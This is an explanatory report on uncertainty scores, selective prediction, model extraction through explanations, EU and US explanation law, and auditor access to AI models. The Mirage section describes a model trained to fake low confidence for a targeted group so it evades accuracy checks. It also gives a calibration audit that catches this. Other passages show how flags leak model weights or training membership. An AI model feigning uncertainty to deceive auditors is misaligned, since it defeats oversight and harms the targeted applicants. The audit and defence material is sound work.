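Selective prediction refers likely mistakes to a person. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a picture of a car sent to the husky classifier, for which every possible answer is wrong. In both cases, software calculates a score for each input and compares it with a threshold.

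*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using a classifier's highest class probability to detect both kinds of example. A randomly chosen correct prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87% of the time on CIFAR-100. The probabilities were still misleading as measures of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits a higher one, so a threshold could separate most of the noise from the digits.

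### Why exact probabilities aren't always enough

Researchers have since tried many other scores. Here are five of them for two pictures, one with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the other with logits of 12, 11 and 10:

| Score | Calculation | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 11, 10 | What the service must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Highest p | 0.67 | 0.67 | The top probability |
| Margin | Highest p − second-highest p | 0.42 | 0.42 | The top two probabilities |
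| Entropy | −Σ p ln(p) | 0.83 | 0.83 | Every probability |
| Maximum logit | Highest z | 2 | 12 | The top logit |
| Energy | −ln(Σ exp(z)) | −2.4 | −12.4 | The energy, or the top logit and its probability |

Both pictures get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A customer who sees only probabilities can't tell the pictures apart, however many decimal places the service returns. Their energies differ by 10, and the second picture's lower energy suggests that it is more like the training data.

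Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain that ordinary training lowers the energy of training examples. They also show how the softmax hides this:

ln(maximum probability) = energy + maximum logit

The log of the confidence is the energy plus the top logit, which is −2.4 + 2 = −0.4 for the first picture and −12.4 + 12 = −0.4 for the second. Familiar pictures tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, and these partly cancel out. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photo and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

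Researchers set each threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar pictures. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar pictures, the maximum-probability check wrongly accepted 51% and the energy check 33%. Training mattered more than the choice of score. Fine-tuning the network on a large collection of unrelated pictures reduced the error to 8.5% for maximum probability, and a version of the fine-tuning designed for energy reduced it to 3.3%. A provider can therefore improve this check a lot without returning any additional output.

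*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on a 1,000-class image classifier. Maximum probability wrongly accepted 57.9% of unfamiliar pictures on average. GEN, a generalised form of entropy, accepted 45.0%, so using the full list of probabilities helped in this test. The paper's own method accepted 39.2% on average, but 70% on the hardest set. Access to a model's internals did not guarantee success, since ASH, which alters the network's internal signals before scoring, accepted 94.8%, about the same as accepting pictures at random.

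Scores that are good at spotting unfamiliar inputs can be worse at spotting ordinary mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared scores on a CIFAR-100 classifier by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. On ordinary test pictures, the rate was 7.0% with maximum probability and 8.8% with maximum logit. When the researchers mixed in pictures of unfamiliar things from another dataset, maximum logit did better, with 27.0% against 32.1% for maximum probability. A hospital concerned about both kinds of failure may want both scores.

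Explanations can also serve as a safety check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) detects unfamiliar inputs using the distance from an input to its counterfactual, the same quantity that membership attacks use. On one set of unfamiliar pictures, this method wrongly accepted 1.55%, compared with 27.2% for the next best detector, but on another set most of the other detectors wrongly accepted fewer.

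### Choosing which answers to refer

For selective prediction, coverage is the share of inputs for which the software accepts the model's answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the numbers for an image classifier that made 708 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures. With entropy as the score, the curve passes through these points:

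| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.1% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% |

Entropy needs every probability, but it was hardly better at detecting mistakes than the top probability alone. Rejecting the 10% of answers with the highest entropy removed 427 of the 708 mistakes, while rejecting the 10% with the lowest top probability removed 425. A combined score that also used distances between the network's internal features did worse. When half of the answers were accepted, 34 of them were wrong instead of 8.

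Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to set a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen target:

1. Collect new examples with known answers and sort them by score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the mistakes among the accepted answers.
3. From that count, calculate an upper limit for the true error rate that holds with high probability.
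4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the range of possible thresholds is used up.

With a target error rate of 1% and a 99.9% chance of meeting it, the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 78.6% of test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0%. A customer who has the scores and enough labelled cases can run this procedure without the provider's help. Even for a single threshold, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% with 99.9% certainty requires at least 688 accepted answers with no mistakes.

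The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be calibrated. Halving every score wouldn't affect the result, but giving many answers the same score would, because their order would be lost.

### What rounding and truncation cost

Rounding confidence scores to one decimal removes the differences between the most confident answers, because every probability from 0.95 up becomes 1.0. Suppose a hospital accepts a model's answer only at a confidence of 0.99 or more. Out of 1,000 answers a day, one per scan, 500 pass, and 2 of those are wrong. Another 200, including 6 wrong ones, have a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99, and rounding would let them pass too.

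After rounding, all 700 scans score 1.0. The hospital can only accept all of them, including 8 mistakes, or refer every scan to a doctor. If it can't tolerate an error rate above 0.5%, its coverage falls from 50% to zero. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that the accuracy lost through ties is at most the size of the largest tied group divided by the number of cases. Here that limit is 70%, which is too high to be reassuring.

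Computers also round numbers internally, and "A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection" measured the damage. The researchers stored a classifier's outputs in 16-bit format to save disk space and found that maximum probability became much worse at spotting mistakes. Very high probabilities had become exactly 1, and their order was lost. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Number format | Vision transformer (98.8% accurate) | Older network (94.4% accurate) |
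|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| 32-bit | 85.9% | 93.7% |
| 16-bit | 69.3% | 92.0% |

*How often a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.*

For the vision transformer, even the standard 32-bit format caused a large loss. In the usual 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, and a service that returned three decimals would round even more coarsely. Three decimals may therefore be too few for a very accurate, very confident model. The paper recommends using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax so that fewer probabilities end up near 1. A provider could do the same before rounding its scores.

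Truncation to the top few classes does less harm. It leaves maximum probability unchanged, and margin needs only the top two classes. Entropy can no longer be calculated exactly, but its range can. If a 100-class model returns only its top two probabilities, 0.67 and 0.24, the remaining 0.09 may belong to one class or be spread over 98, so the entropy is between 0.83 and 1.24. When the top probability is 0.99, the range is at most about 0.05 wide, so truncation has little effect on the answers a hospital is most likely to accept.

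### Spotting a language model's mistakes

For language models, the simplest check is perplexity, which measures how unlikely the answer was under the model. It is e to the power of the average negative log-probability per token. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a perplexity of 1.6, and a higher value suggests a mistake. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so the customer doesn't need the alternatives at each step.

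Customers who can't get log-probabilities, as with OpenAI's models when reasoning is on, can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors under the same conditions. They measured these costs on a small open model, averaged over four sets of questions and tasks:

| Detector | Log-probabilities | Extra answers per question | Detection | Time per 100 questions |
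|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Needed | 0 | 77.3% | 4.5 seconds |
| Length-normalised entropy | Needed | 5 | 81.5% | 435 seconds |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | Not needed | 5 | 79.2% | 444 seconds |
| Lexical similarity (shared wording) | Not needed | 5 | 76.8% | 435 seconds |
| Asking the model how confident it is | Not needed | 1, very short | 57.7% | 10.9 seconds |

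*Detection is how often a random wrong answer got a higher risk score than a random right one.*

Withholding log-probabilities makes checking much slower and more expensive, but only slightly less accurate. Comparing repeated answers worked about as well as perplexity, but took almost 100 times as long. On a commercial service, the customer would also pay for six answers instead of one. Over all 17 data sets, detectors that used log-probabilities averaged 66.5% on this model, and those that used only text averaged 66.1%. For another model, Qwen3-8B, the averages were 64.6% and 60.6%.

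The ranking of individual detectors is less certain. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. It scored best in *HalluScan* (2026), reaching 68.8% with five runs of the model, while a check that needed no extra runs reached 58.4%. In Li and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy took as long as the other sampling methods but reached only 64.4%, well below perplexity. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that use only text and found that none was consistently best.

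Some customers can use another model's probabilities instead. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) scores answers to maths problems by running them through two small open models. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses distillation to estimate how uncertain a closed model is. A provider that hides log-probabilities to discourage copying therefore gives honest customers a reason to train models on its answers, and its detectors may wrongly flag those customers as copiers.

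### Returning only a flag

The provider can instead run the check itself and return the model's answer with a flag, such as "refer to a doctor". It can use the logits, the energy or the network's internal features without disclosing them. The customer may get a better check than it could build from rounded probabilities, and an attacker gets only one extra bit per query.

That can be enough to extract a simple model. Suppose the bank returns its decisions without scores, but flags every application where the winning decision has a probability below 0.8. Decisions alone don't distinguish the loan model from the doubled copy, but the flag does, by the same method that worked on rounded scores. With debt and years in job at zero, the decision changes at an income of 0.25 (z = 0) and the flag disappears at 0.943 (z = 1.39), so the weight on income must be 2. The competitor has to know the 0.8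 threshold, but a bank that promises a certain standard of review may have to publish it.

A flag can also reveal membership. In the likelihood-ratio example, models trained on the photo had an average logit of 4, and other models had an average of 2. With a threshold of 0.99, the photo would go unflagged for 28% of the models trained on it and 0.5% of the others. An unflagged answer would therefore favour membership by almost 60 to 1, more than the 24 to 1 for an exact score of 0.99, because an unflagged score may be far above 0.99. The strict thresholds that suit medicine leave fewer answers unflagged, but each unflagged answer can reveal more about the training data.

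The customer also loses control over the threshold, which a hospital may need to adjust from day to day. But if the provider let callers choose a threshold with each query, an attacker could submit the same input ten times, halve the score's possible range each time, and learn the score to within 0.001. It would be safer to fix one threshold per account and allow only occasional changes.

Above all, the customer has to trust the flag. The customer can check for missed mistakes by comparing unflagged answers with known outcomes, but confirming that a flag was justified is much harder, especially when the provider withholds the model's answer.

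### Proving that an abstention is honest

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest lender could turn away applicants it doesn't want by labeling them "uncertain" and sending them through a burdensome review instead of refusing them. Regulators would see fewer refusals, and the model would still look accurate.

The Mirage attack trains a model normally on most records, but trains it to give the right answer with low confidence for a chosen group. With two classes and the setting used for credit data, the target is 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one. The chosen group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The attack lowered their confidence scores, while the model's overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%, so an accuracy test would not have detected the attack.

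A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A lender could use one to prove that its secret model really produced a given score. But this wouldn't expose Mirage, because the false uncertainty is part of the model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore test calibration, since a model that is 60% confident and right 94% of the time is suspiciously modest:

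1. The lender commits to its model cryptographically, so that it can't swap in another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies records with known outcomes. The lender runs the model on them and proves that it did so correctly.
3. The protocol sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a public limit.

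Mirage raised the credit model's overall calibration error from 0.9% to 2.9%, and the gap in the bin it targeted was 11.4%. The audit took 0.42 seconds per record for this model, or about 7 minutes for 1,000 records. For a larger model that predicts age from faces, the audit would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per record, or almost four days for 1,000 faces.

The auditor's records must include enough people from the group that the lender targeted. In the credit data, that group made up only 2.2% of records, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 22 of its members. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection got worse as they removed records from the targeted group. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can be badly calibrated without anyone intending it.

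This audit method works better for some flags than others. An auditor can check a confidence of 60% against the observed error rate, but an energy score of −7 doesn't imply an error rate. A lender that rejected applicants as "unlike our training data" would need a different audit, perhaps one that compares how often the lender flags similar people from different groups.

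## What explanations does the law require when a model is confidential?

Under both EU and US law, a company's main duty is to give a person a true and understandable account of one decision. Neither requires the company to publish its model or answer unlimited questions about it. Many of the clearest rules concern lending, so the applicant refused by the loan model would have rights under several of them.

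### Credit scores under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts a company's solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make them in some cases, for example when a contract requires it, but the person can then ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

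Lenders often buy scores from a separate agency. This left a gap in the law, because the lender made the decision without knowing how the score worked, while the agency could argue that it had decided nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German agency SCHUFA. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, an agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score. The duties therefore apply to the agency, which has the model and wants to keep it secret.

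### A refusal over €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed how much such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but she got no further information and had to go to court again to enforce the ruling.

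The second court appointed an expert, who said that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. If the bank in the loan example sent its refused applicant a file like this, anyone who read it would have the whole model without querying it.

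The CJEU requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, briefly and in plain language. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its model is complicated.

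The Court rejected the formula because it is a bad explanation, not because it is secret. A formula as short as the loan model's might be clear enough for some applicants, and the Court did not decide whether a court could order a lender to disclose one. But the Court quoted official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm.

The words "actually applied" limit the defences discussed earlier. A bank can leave out detail, but if it adds noise that makes income look like the main reason when the main reason was debt, it is no longer explaining what it did. The same doubt applies to a LIME explanation that fits the model badly.

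### Who decides what counts as a trade secret?

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person can't be refused all information.

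If the bank claimed that its three weights were secret, it would have to show them to the authority. The authority might agree and let the applicant have only a counterfactual. The applicant would at least know that somebody independent had looked at the weights. (How much more an authority or auditor should see than the public is a separate question.)

The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data. The expert's list of scores would have raised this problem, as would a hospital's explanation that showed one patient other patients' scans.

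### Are counterfactuals enough?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without revealing the model's internal workings. At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people any right to have an individual decision explained. The CJEU has since recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", and its judgment supports their proposal by suggesting that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

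This is a suggestion to one court about one kind of profiling, so it doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will always be enough. It also allows disclosures that reveal very different amounts about the model. "With debt of 0.267 instead of 0.4, we would have approved you" reveals one point on the boundary. "Each extra 0.1 of debt lowers your score by 0.3, and each extra 0.1 of income raises it by 0.2" also describes the effect of a change, but it reveals two of the three weights.

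The first sentence alone would probably not be enough. It mentions only debt, so the applicant couldn't tell that the bank also used income and years in the job, and the Court wants people to know which data a company used. Listing all three features would fix this and reveal little, since the applicant supplied most of the data.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticised counterfactuals more broadly in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). A change in a feature may not correspond to anything a person can do, or may have drawbacks elsewhere in their life. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job starts again at zero years in that job. The lender must also choose which of many possible changes to mention, and this gives it a lot of power over what the applicant learns.

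A counterfactual is also a limited basis for a complaint, because it shows the applicant how to satisfy the rule but not whether the rule is fair. If the bank had recorded the wrong debt, the applicant would discover this from their data, which they can request under a different part of Article 15. A counterfactual plus that data seems a reasonable minimum for contesting one's own refusal, but it is close to useless for showing that a model disadvantages a whole group.

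### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Four articles are relevant here:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
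- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against "confidentiality attacks".
- Article 86 lets a person who is seriously affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A provider therefore has to make its system interpretable and protect it against attacks that use its outputs. The Act doesn't specify how to balance the two, but it distinguishes between recipients. A bank's loan officers may need feature attributions for every case, while the applicant is entitled only to the main elements of the decision. Article 86 can also provide a right to an explanation where the GDPR doesn't, because it covers decisions in which a person made the final choice.

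Most of these duties do not apply yet. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

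It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is in a different chapter from the other three articles, so it may have begun to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which is in the same chapter as the delayed duties. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could face a dispute over whether it applied yet.

### Will the GDPR change too?

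The GDPR amendments are not yet law. Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a proposal in the governments' text that could matter for model extraction. A company could treat a person's requests as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". The example is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. A competitor that wants a free copy of a model might not fit that description, since it aims to gain something. But the GDPR already lets companies refuse clearly excessive requests, especially repetitive ones.

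The original proposal would also change Article 22. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could justify automated decisions by designing its service to depend on them. Companies could then lawfully automate more decisions, but people would still be entitled to explanations of them unless the final law also weakens Article 15.

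### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, US law has entitled refused credit applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach the required score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The commentary also says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it could simply give "length of employment" as a reason.

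A lender that uses a scoring system can choose between several methods of finding the reasons. The commentary accepts a comparison with the average applicant, or with applicants who only just passed. For the loan model, the first comparison gives exactly the SHAP values. Suppose that applicants who just passed had an average income of 0.65, debt of 0.35 and 0.25 for years in the job:

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
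|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| Years in job | −0.2 | +0.05 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, while income is the main reason under the second, where years in the job isn't a reason at all. Both answers are true, which supports the critics' point about the lender's power to choose. The letter lists only the names of the factors, so a competitor who reads it learns roughly which features matter but none of the numbers.

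The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023, it added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on the sample form if that isn't the real one. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" is generally too vague a reason to give.

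It is unclear whether the CFPB still endorses the circulars in late 2026. They only interpret the law, so lenders would owe specific and accurate reasons even without them. The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (National Law Review, 2026) lists core changes to the rules on discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes. The most important change removes liability for neutral rules that unintentionally harm a protected group. A refused applicant can still learn that debt was the reason, but has less use for evidence that the lender's rule on debt harms one group more than others.

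### State laws

A privacy rule in the Code of Colorado Regulations requires some companies to explain in plain language the logic behind their profiling. This explanation describes the process in general, so it reveals much less than an explanation of one person's case would.

A stronger law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. When an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company must describe the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also name the system, its version and its developer, and list the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. The person can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide if commercially reasonable.

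The reviewer has to know the principal factors behind the output, but the company doesn't have to show the model's weights or other trade secrets to the reviewer or the applicant. Unlike a company in the EU, it can decide for itself to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. The applicant can't sue under the law, so only the state's attorney general could challenge a doubtful claim of secrecy.

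The attorney general's draft rules from August were more demanding. The National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that companies would have to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and would break the rules if they could not explain those reasons accurately. The state revised the disclosure duties in October and adopted final rules in November, so the final requirements may differ. Enforcement may also be delayed because xAI has challenged the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that if xAI files a motion, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on it.

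Under the Colorado law, a lender does not need to send a second letter if its federal credit notice also contains what the state requires. According to PYMNTS, California's rules require notice, a way to opt out and access to data on request. Companies that already use automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

These are the outputs most likely to satisfy each duty, and what they would reveal about the loan model:

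| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Output likely to be enough | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | In force | A list of the data used and a counterfactual | The features and one point on the boundary |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Disputable until December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Roughly which features mattered |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From December 2027 | Attributions or similar tools for the bank's staff | Possibly every weight, but only to staff |
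| Regulation B | In force | Up to about four specific reasons | Which features counted most against one person |
| Colorado's 2026 law | From January 2027, if the courts allow it | The system's role and, on request, details of the system and data; probably specific reasons | Much the same as Regulation B, plus the version |

### One letter and an open interface

The refused applicant can show how much these disclosures differ. The loan model has four secret numbers, the three weights and the intercept. Suppose the applicant passes the bank's letter on to a competitor:

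| What the bank disclosed | What the competitor learns |
|---|---|
| "Debt and income were the main reasons" | None of the four numbers |
| "You would have needed a debt of 0.267" | One point on the boundary |
| The same sentence, plus the approval probability of 0.40 | The weight on debt |
| Three ways to be approved, each changing one feature, plus the probability | All four numbers |
| Unlimited access to exact probabilities | All four numbers, after four queries |

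In the third row, a probability of 0.40 corresponds to a logit of −0.4, and lowering debt by 0.133 raises the logit to zero, so the coefficient on debt is 0.4 divided by −0.133, or −3. An applicant in the EU could well get both the probability and the required change in debt, since the CJEU said that the Austrian customer could use her right of access to get the credit profile itself.

The fourth row shows that giving each person one explanation discloses little only if the explanation is small. The loan model is tiny, though. If a linear model had 200 features, a letter with one change and a probability would reveal only one of the 200 weights, and most letters would probably name the same few important features. A competitor with unlimited access to probabilities could choose its inputs and recover the whole model with 201 queries. With a neural network or a forest, one letter would reveal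 even less, but an open interface would still allow the extraction attacks described earlier.

The law requires a letter of explanation to the applicant, but not an online tool that anyone can query. The GDPR's right belongs to a real person and covers that person's own data, so a competitor can't use it to get explanations for invented applicants. Regulation B likewise covers people who have applied for credit. A website where anyone can enter made-up numbers and see what would change the bank's decision may help customers, but the bank offers it by choice and can limit it.

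Letters can still reveal a model when people combine them. Three refused applicants who compared their counterfactuals could usually work out the loan model's whole boundary, and an advice website might collect hundreds of letters about a more complicated model. This would be slower than querying an interface, because nobody could choose the inputs and the bank might change its model in the meantime. Colorado's version numbers would help the website work out which letters describe the same version of the model. A bank worried about this could suggest one or two realistic changes to each applicant, rounded so that anyone who follows the advice is still approved.

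## Can auditors get richer outputs than ordinary users?

Providers can give auditors richer outputs than they give the public, and some AI companies have begun to do so. They do this through access tiers, which define how rich each group's outputs are and the conditions for receiving them. The public might get only a label or a confidence band, while the staff who run a system get calibrated scores, and vetted auditors get logits, gradients or reasoning traces.

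GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* was an early proposal to give researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users have. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, called this "differentiated access". Under their proposal, researchers would receive sensitive outputs only once the provider trusted them, and only the outputs their project needed.

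Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to language models. These are the main outputs at each level:

| Level | Outputs | Main benefit for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers, sometimes with reasoning traces | Finds obvious weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, logits, some activations (the network's internal signals) | Measures behaviour more precisely |
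| White-box | Gradients and all activations as well | Can uncover faults that answers don't show |

Experts disagree about how to classify access to reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues count full traces as black-box access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) count them as grey-box access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the think tank RUSI. The stricter grey-box classification fits current practice better, since companies hide full traces from customers to prevent distillation.

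### What can't auditors test with answers alone?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read answers will miss serious faults. One reason is that some faults are rare. Suppose a language model chooses a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. An auditor would have to ask the question 2,995 times for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An auditor with log-probabilities could get the probability of 0.001 from a single response.

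Gradients help auditors search for inputs that make a model fail, because they show which small changes to an input most affect the output. Without gradients, an auditor has to estimate those effects from many queries.

Answers also provide only weak evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might pander to users' political views. An auditor could collect many answers without any pandering, but the next question might still produce it. With access to activations, the auditor could test whether a classifier can use them to predict if the user is liberal or conservative. If it can't, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might succeed.

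*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit requires at least black-box access. Black-box access works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that ordinary answers were enough for many evaluations at the time, although researchers expected to need deeper access as models improved. One interviewee was fairly confident that no method of interpreting a model's internals was ready to support firm safety claims. These findings are three years old, and the methods may have improved since.

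The case for giving auditors richer outputs is weaker for simple models. An auditor with exact probabilities can already work out the whole loan model, and so would learn nothing new from a gradient.

### What did evaluators get in 2026?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

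According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers received work laptops, office space and internal tools. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so they would see logits or gradients only if those teams do. METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels:

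| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (METR) | Close to an employee's | No permission needed, but Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions |
| Middle | More information than at the lowest level | No permission needed |
| Lowest (SecureBio and others) | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |

Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture, among other things. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic as able to require redactions, not just request them. The restriction on architecture matters for richer outputs because an evaluator with enough logits could calculate a model's width.

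OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

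Hurel and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But the institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources".

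Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers don't cover narrow systems such as the bank's loan model.

### How can a provider limit what auditors take away?

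Hurel and colleagues recommend that providers vet third parties, screen their staff and check their security before giving them access. The RUSI report rates the risk of model theft as medium when evaluators receive a model's outputs, including logits, and high when they can read its internals. These ratings are informed judgements based partly on expert workshops, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

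Separate tiers let a provider set different query limits for auditors and customers. But a limit high enough for a useful audit can also be high enough for an auditor to copy some models, so the provider also has to control what information leaves the audit.

Auditors could work at the provider's offices or use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where they can run tests without copying the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

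Casper and colleagues describe a third option, in which auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and the provider runs them on the real one. For example, an auditor could submit code that calculates gradients for 1,000 lung scans and returns only their average share that falls outside the lungs. The auditor would learn whether the model relies on the wrong part of the image without seeing any of the gradients.

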